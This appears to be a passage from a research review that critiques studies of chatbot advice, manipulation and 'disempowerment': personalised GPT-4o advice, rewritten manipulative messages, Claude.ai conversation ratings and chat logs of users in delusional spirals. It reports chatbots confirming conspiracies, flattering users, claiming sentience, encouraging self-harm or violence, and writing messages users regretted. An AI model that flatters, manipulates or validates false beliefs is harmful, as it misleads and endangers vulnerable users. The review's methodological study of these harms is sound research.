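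When GPT-4o had access to people's personal details, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not. People with the personalised version also reported higher well-being on average, so a high rate of compliance is not itself a sign of harm.

People don't accept all AI advice so readily. *Tailored to you* (2026), a later longitudinal study of personalised models, cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

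Luettgau and colleagues did not label any conversations as manipulative, but they had a model check every reply for harmful advice and blocked the ones it flagged. A later manual review found that 0.09% of all replies were potentially harmful, and that 22 participants would have received at least one. The results therefore show what happens after people get mostly sound advice from an assistant with no hidden goal.

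### One week after manipulative messages

In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) used software to rewrite neutral chatbot responses so that they appealed to authority, emotional urgency, other people's behaviour or the good of the community. Each of 120 participants completed 12 tasks with a mixture of neutral responses and rewritten ones, which the researchers classed as manipulative. They report results for the same day, 24 hours later and a week later.

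A "behavioral vulnerability" score between 0 and 1 combines compliance, trust and emotional reaction. Separate measures cover how far the effects persisted after a week (an index) and how quickly people returned to normal (a recovery rate).

| Type of message | Vulnerability on the day | Persistence after one week | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Emotional urgency | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
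| Behaviour of others | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Good of the community | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Neutral | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Authority had the largest immediate effect and the slowest recovery, but it is hard to say what this means for any individual. The paper does not report what participants did at the two follow-ups or how many returned, and it gives no formula for the persistence index. The recovery rate comes from a model borrowed from the study of epidemics, in which people move from "susceptible" to "influenced" to "recovered", so it depends partly on how well that model fits. The neutral messages also have a persistence score of 0.32, even though there was no manipulation to recover from. The index must therefore include something else, such as people's ordinary willingness to accept a suggestion.

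The later results are also hard to link to a particular kind of message. The main statistical test has 476 degrees of freedom (4 × 119), as expected if all 120 people saw all five kinds of message. In that case, a change in someone's trust in AI after a week could have come from any of them. This would be less of a concern if the follow-up asked about each original decision separately. The participants had also read and commented on other people's accounts of their decisions, which may also have influenced the results.

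The paper also reports that recovery was 28% slower after three or more manipulative interactions. But anyone who saw all five kinds of message had at least four such interactions, so it is unclear who was in the comparison group.

The vulnerability score is hard to interpret too. Its formula adds points when trust is lower, and the paper defines its trust measure as the change in a person's trust in AI. Someone who spotted a trick and became suspicious could therefore score as more vulnerable. The paper also gives two different correlations between the strength of the manipulation and this score, 0.71 in one part and 0.90 in another, with no explanation for the difference.

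Even with better measures, the study could not show that people ended up worse off. It recorded whether they complied with a suggestion, but not whether the suggestion was good for them, and it did not measure regret, decision quality or belief accuracy. An effect that lasts a week may be harmful, or it may be like the shifts in political opinion that partly persisted for a month in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, on questions with no agreed right answer.

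### Adding a label to a follow-up study

Of the studies in this section, only Asif and colleagues' compares manipulative with neutral messages and measures an outcome on a later day.

| Study | Manipulation label | Last measurement | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | Every assistant was manipulative | Same session | Belief shift, plan to act on the advice |
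| Liang and colleagues | None | Same session | Satisfaction, true utility, returns |
| Stachowicz and Idzikowska | None | Same session | Imagined regret |
| Luettgau and colleagues | None | Two to three weeks | Following the advice, well-being |
| Asif and colleagues | Assigned by the researchers | One week | Compliance, trust and emotion |

The easiest way to get both labels and follow-up data might be to have an LLM judge rate the transcripts from Luettgau and colleagues' trial, which already followed up with participants. But the judge would probably flag too few conversations. In Akbulut and colleagues' simulations, an LLM judge flagged 1.9% of replies from a model whose task was simply to help. If GPT-4o had the same rate and each conversation contained ten replies, about 17% of conversations would include a flagged reply. That is about 330 of the roughly 1,900 people who received advice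 and answered the second survey. The earlier example needed about 430 people per group to detect a five-point difference in regret, even with perfect labels, and many of these flags would be false.

A new trial could create larger groups by randomly assigning users to receive low-risk advice with or without manipulative tactics. For instance, an assistant could recommend a daily walk either by describing the benefits or by making the user feel guilty about their family. Both groups would get the same advice, so later differences between them would come from the tactic.

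At the follow-up, researchers could first ask people whether they had taken the advice and whether they regretted their decision. They would then reveal the tactic, ask about regret again and let people reconsider. If they revealed the tactic first, they could not tell whether someone already regretted the decision or began to regret it only after learning about the guilt trip.

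## Ratings and expressed regret in real conversations

Chatbot companies hold records of millions of real conversations, including some in which users come back to say how the advice turned out. Unlike most participants in experiments, these users bring their own problems and live with the results. However, they were not randomly assigned to advisers, and researchers usually know only what the users typed.

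In *Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of such records, Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of disempowerment on Claude.ai. They released the study in January 2026, and their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives the same sample size and main findings.

### How 1.5 million conversations became a few hundred

Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, language models read the conversations and the researchers saw only ratings and summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out conversations with little bearing on disempowerment, such as coding help, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the sample.

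Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of disempowerment potential. If the potential was at least moderate, Opus also looked for actualized disempowerment, meaning signs in the transcript that the distortion had occurred. The percentages in the table are shares of the whole sample.

| Kind of distortion | What raises the rating | Severe potential | Moderate or severe potential | Actualized |
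|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms doubtful beliefs or makes things up | 0.076% | 0.48% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user relies on Claude to decide what is right or who is a good person | 0.05% | 0.53% | None found |
| Action | The user hands over personal decisions, or lets Claude write personal messages | 0.02% | 0.88% | 0.018% |

It would be a mistake to divide 0.048 by 0.076 and conclude that nearly two-thirds of severe cases came true, because the actualized cases include conversations with only moderate potential. About 720 conversations showed actualized reality distortion, a tenth of the 7,200 with moderate or severe potential for it. About 270 showed actualized action distortion, or 2% of 13,172. (Both shares assume that Opus looked for each kind of actualized distortion only where it had found potential for the same kind.)

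To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Agreement within one level is easy to reach on a four-level scale, because a judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". A one-level difference can also change whether a conversation counts as flagged, since "moderate" does and "mild" doesn't.

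The researchers deliberately included many severe cases among the 50, so the test can't show how often Opus raises false alarms in ordinary traffic. If it wrongly gave a severe reality rating to 0.5% of the screened conversations, those mistakes would make up almost half of the roughly 1,140 severe cases.

The check on actualized disempowerment was smaller still. Sharma and colleagues adjusted the instructions until Opus agreed with them on a handful of real examples. They argue, reasonably, that if Opus were prone to false alarms, it would have produced many in the larger dataset they had searched. But if Opus wrongly detected regret in even 1% of the conversations flagged for action distortion, those errors would account for about 130 of the 270 actualized cases.

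The study probably missed some cases too. In a separate test, the screening step threw out 12% of the conversations that the full ratings would have flagged for moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actualized disempowerment are probably too low, mainly because many users never return to report what happened.

### Users often asked for the influence

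The label in this study is disempowerment potential, not manipulation. Claude had no known hidden goal, and users often sought the influence. For example, some asked "am I crazy?" about a suspected conspiracy and Claude answered "CONFIRMED", while others asked what to text a partner and Claude wrote the message. Reality distortion potential came most often from Claude agreeing with users, as in the conspiracy example, and less often from Claude making things up. In its summary of the study, Anthropic concludes that users "are not being passively manipulated" and are voluntarily giving up their judgement.

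People who ask for advice can still be manipulated, as the borrower's case shows. Anthropic's point fairly describes the common patterns, but the study did not check individual conversations for false urgency, guilt or other manipulative cues.

The two labels can therefore differ. A conversation in which someone begs Claude to plan every hour of her day may get a severe rating for action distortion potential even if Claude's suggestions are honest and sensible. The borrower's conversation might get a low rating because she asked about one decision and Opus could not have known that the deadline was false.

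The label can have little to do with the quality of the advice, as an example from another part of the paper shows. An overwhelmed user with a report due hasn't eaten by one in the afternoon and asks the assistant to decide what to do. One reply orders the user to stop and eat immediately. The other also recommends stopping to eat, but adds that the user knows the situation best and asks what sounds doable. The researchers' automated grader classed the first reply as supporting disempowerment and the second as avoiding it, although the immediate outcome is the same if the user eats lunch either way.

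The rating also depends partly on how the user responds. Under the instructions for reality distortion, users in severe cases rarely or never push back, and frequent pushback can lower the rating. If Claude makes the same false claim to two people and only one believes it, the believer's conversation is more likely to get a high rating. A later finding that users in highly rated conversations hold more false beliefs would partly reflect this rule.

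### Regretted messages and lasting beliefs

Opus's summaries of the actualized cases describe two very different reactions. In one group of about 50, users had sent romantic interests, relatives and former partners messages that Claude drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some reported that the other person had blocked them or that a family conflict had worsened.

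In another group of about 50, users had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies or other distorted accounts of reality. They told Claude "you've opened my eyes", and some ended relationships, confronted people or prepared public announcements. The harms mentioned in the summary include financial losses, legal trouble and social isolation. Most of these users still held their beliefs and expressed no regret.

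One explanation is that the two groups got different kinds of feedback. A badly judged text message may bring an angry reply within minutes. But someone who believes his neighbours are spying on him can treat almost anything as further proof, so he may never regret acting on that belief.

The difference in regret between the two groups comes partly from how they were defined. To count as actualized action distortion, a conversation had to show both that the user acted because of Claude and that the user regretted it, resented it or recognised that the action didn't reflect their own judgement. Actualized reality distortion required only signs that the user had adopted a false belief. Regret is therefore expected in the first group, and doesn't show that people who send AI-drafted messages usually regret them. The lack of regret in the second group is more informative, because the definition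 neither required nor excluded it.

Luck can also affect who joins the first group. One example of actualized action distortion is a user who reports that relatives are upset because of something Claude suggested saying. If two users send the same drafted message and only one gets an angry reply, only that one is likely to come back and complain. The instructions require a link between the bad result and Claude's influence, but a user upset about a result may be quicker to see one.

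The reality category requires the belief to be false or unfounded, which is often hard to check because the most common subject of reality distortion potential was what other people think and feel. If Claude assures someone that her ex-husband still loves her, nobody can tell from the transcript whether he does. Sharma and colleagues also found during development that the summaries of conversations were not always accurate, so the details of these groups are best treated as rough descriptions.

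### Nobody counted regret in the other conversations

Opus looked for actualized disempowerment only in conversations it had already flagged, so the study has no regret rate for the others.

About 2% of the conversations flagged for action distortion potential contained regret or something close to it. The published figures don't establish how common this was in the other 97,000 or so screened conversations. The same rate there would mean the flag had no predictive value, while a rate of 0.2% would mean regret was ten times as common in flagged conversations.

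Within the flagged group, Sharma and colleagues found that signs of actualized disempowerment became more common as four features of the conversation became more severe: the user's vulnerability, emotional attachment to Claude, dependence on it and treatment of it as an authority. Attachment and treating Claude as an authority had the strongest links to these signs.

This is the closest the study comes to testing prediction, but the same model rated both sides of the comparison from the same transcript, so one remark can count twice. For example, "I keep coming back to you even though I know I shouldn't" gives Opus evidence of dependence, and the instructions also list it as an example of actualized action distortion. Vulnerable users may also report more regret whatever Claude does, as in the earlier example of anxious users.

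Another limitation is that Opus could find regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. If the borrower signed the mortgage, learned a month later that she had been tricked and opened a new chat to ask about her rights, the study would record no regret in the first conversation. People who return to the old conversation may also be unrepresentative, because someone whose message went badly might be more likely to come back for help than someone whose message went well.

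Anthropic could learn more from the same kind of data by splitting each transcript at the point where the user reports having acted. One judge would rate the messages before that point, and another would look for regret in the messages after it. Doing the same for unflagged conversations would give the missing comparison rate, though only for people who came back.

### What users' ratings can and can't reveal

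Claude.ai users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply, which sends the conversation up to that point to Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues applied their own ratings to 563,612 of these conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Overall, 79.8% had a thumbs up.

Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs up than this baseline for all three kinds of distortion. The share was also higher for conversations with actualized reality distortion, but it was well below the baseline for those with actualized action distortion or actualized value judgement distortion.

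The result for value judgements is hard to trust. Sharma and colleagues could not find a clear example to check that part of their method against, and they found no cases in the main sample. They don't explain what the low-rated cases were, so the judge may have mislabelled some or all of them.

The low ratings for action distortion are easier to explain because, as Sharma and colleagues point out, its signs often include regret. If someone writes "you made me do stupid things" and then clicks thumbs down, the rating repeats the complaint, so it isn't separate evidence that flagged advice led to a bad result.

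Anthropic reports that users tend to view potentially disempowering exchanges favourably in the moment but rate them poorly when they appear to have acted on them. The study did not follow anyone from a first rating to a second one. The high and low ratings come from different conversations, and probably mostly from different people, so they don't show that users in general approved of the advice at first and regretted it later. The low-rated group also excludes users who acted on Claude's advice and were happy with the result, because it only includes conversations that contained regret or something similar. Anthropic does note the main exception to the poor ratings, which is that users who appeared to act on false beliefs still gave good ones.

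Some users may well have approved of a reply and regretted it later, but these data would usually miss that because the researchers analysed each conversation only up to the reply the user rated. If someone gave a drafted message a thumbs up, sent it and came back the next day regretting it, the analysis would include only the thumbs up.

It is also uncertain how much users prefer the flagged conversations. Between 73% and 76% of ratings were positive in the last three months of 2024, compared with between 81% and 84% from June 2025 onwards. Flagged conversations also became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025. They therefore come disproportionately from months when ratings were higher overall, while the baseline is an average over the whole period. If all the flagged conversations were spread evenly across June to October 2025, about 83% of their ratings would be positive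 even if users liked them no more than other conversations from those months. Comparing flagged and unflagged conversations from the same month would remove this problem.

Sharma and colleagues offer another clue that users may prefer these conversations. In months when a larger share of the rated conversations were about mental health and psychology, a larger share also had disempowerment potential (a correlation of 0.92). For software development, the correlation was -0.92. But there were only about 14 months of data, and the shares for mental health and psychology and for disempowerment potential both rose over that period, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

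Even with these doubts, the good ratings for actualized reality distortion are a reason not to use satisfaction to measure outcomes. A developer who searched for harm among the thumbs-down conversations would find some of the messages users regretted but miss many of the false beliefs. Liang and colleagues found a similar problem in their shopping experiment, where buyers' first ratings did not reflect how much worse their purchases were. The borrower would probably have clicked thumbs up on the evening she signed, pleased that the assistant had warned her about the deadline.

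A thumbs up is not evidence of harm either. Users may give one because the answer was clear, the tone was friendly or they were relieved to have made a decision, and all of these can happen with good advice. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that encouraged them to think for themselves.

Sharma and colleagues used a preference model, which scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them, to test whether training on preferences would encourage disempowering replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering the user, and generated 32 possible replies to each. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not substantially change the share that were disempowering, so the model offered little protection against them. The model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, so this result may not show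 what would happen if a developer trained directly on thumbs-up ratings.

### Transcripts from people who reported harm

Another approach is to read the conversations of people who have already come to harm. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, did this with 19 users whose chatbot conversations showed signs of delusion, a belief that doesn't change despite conflicting evidence. Some had responded to a survey for people who felt a chatbot had harmed them. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation, and several had appeared in news reports.

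The 19 users and their chatbots exchanged 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. When the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o. Stanford's news article *When AI relationships trigger ‘delusional spirals’* describes the data as 19 conversations, which makes the study sound much smaller than it was. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Others damaged their relationships or careers. Journalists confirmed some of the events. The researchers interviewed many of the users for a related study but had no official diagnoses.

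Moore and colleagues wrote a list of 28 features that a message might have, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash checked each message for them. Some of the results are striking:

- The chatbots gave grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages.
- They claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages.
- All 19 users expressed a romantic or friendly bond with the chatbot.
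- When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%.

The researchers checked by hand all the messages that Gemini had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages but only 82 of 133 violent ones. The paper reports in some places that the chatbots encouraged violent thoughts a third of the time, and in another that they did so 17% of the time. The lower figure may be a mistake, because it almost matches the share of cases in which the chatbots discouraged violence (16.7%).

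Gemini agreed with the majority of human raters on 77.9% of a sample of 560 decisions about whether a message had a particular feature, but agreement varied widely between features. Agreement on whether the chatbot claimed abilities it lacked was barely better than chance (0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so statistics about that feature mean little.

These features are not manipulation labels. Some, such as flattery and claims to understand the user better than anyone else does, could be manipulative. Others are ordinary parts of conversation, such as summarising what the user had just said, which the chatbots did in 36.3% of their messages and which therapists and customer-service staff also do. Jared Moore, the paper's first author, told Stanford that the problem was less "the evil AI" than poorly calibrated social behaviour.

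The transcripts show what chatbots said and in what order. When one user talked of killing people at an AI company, a chatbot described how he might take revenge, and one such reply is enough to show that the safeguards failed. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages.

Conversations went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romantic messages may have kept users engaged, or users who were already engaged may have been more likely to become romantic. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations and call for studies that follow people over time.

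### What selecting for harm leaves out

Everyone in Moore and colleagues' study reported harm or had a family member who did. The study can therefore show how often harmed users received a certain kind of message, but not how often people who receive such messages are harmed.

Suppose 100 users become delusional after a chatbot tells them it is conscious. If the chatbot told a million users this, one in 10,000 was harmed, but if it told only 1,000, one in ten was. Researchers who collected only the 100 harmed users' transcripts could not distinguish these cases, because the messages would be the same in both.

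They also couldn't tell whether the claim did any harm. It might be just as common in the conversations of people who enjoy long philosophical chats with a chatbot and stay well. Some of the harmed users may also have been developing a delusion before they mentioned it to a chatbot. The chatbot's agreement may have made the delusion worse, made no difference, or changed only its subject.

The researchers excluded transcripts that showed no evidence of delusions, so although all 19 users had delusional conversations, we can't infer from this sample how common delusions are among people who feel harmed by a chatbot. Recruiting people who report harm also favours those who have realised, or whose relatives have realised, that something went wrong. The users in Sharma and colleagues' study who thanked Claude for opening their eyes would probably not answer an advertisement about harmful chatbots.

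Lawsuits and medical records involve similar selection. Moore and colleagues mention seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025, whose allegations included dependency, delusions and suicide. A complaint presents one side's account, and lawyers quote the messages that help their client. Moore and colleagues also cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes that identified 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Such notes can provide a clinician's view of a patient's condition, which chat transcripts lack. But they include chatbot use only if the patient or psychiatrist brought it up and someone wrote it down. Patients whose chatbot use did them no harm may have had no reason to discuss it.

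Epidemiologists have a standard way to learn more from cases like these, called a case-control study. They compare people who came to harm with similar people who didn't, and check how many in each group had a particular exposure. In an invented example, the chatbot claimed to be conscious in the transcripts of 90 of 100 harmed users and 60 of 100 unharmed ones. The odds of having received the claim are 90/10 = 9 in the first group and 60/40 = 1.5 in the second, so the odds ratio is

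9 / 1.5 = 6.

When the harm is rare, this means people who received the claim were about six times as likely to be harmed as people who didn't. If 90 of the unharmed users had received it too, the ratio would be 1, meaning the claim had no association with harm. The method can't measure how common the harm is, because the researchers choose how many people to include in each group.

For manipulation labels, researchers would need transcripts from people who regretted a decision and from people who made a similar decision and didn't regret it. The earlier rules for hiding outcomes from raters would also apply. Choosing the second group well would be hard. Comparing heavy users with occasional ones would exaggerate the role of any tactic that appears more often in long conversations. But if a tactic harms people partly by keeping them talking, comparing only people with equally long conversations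 would hide some of its effect. Researchers should therefore report results with and without matching on conversation length.
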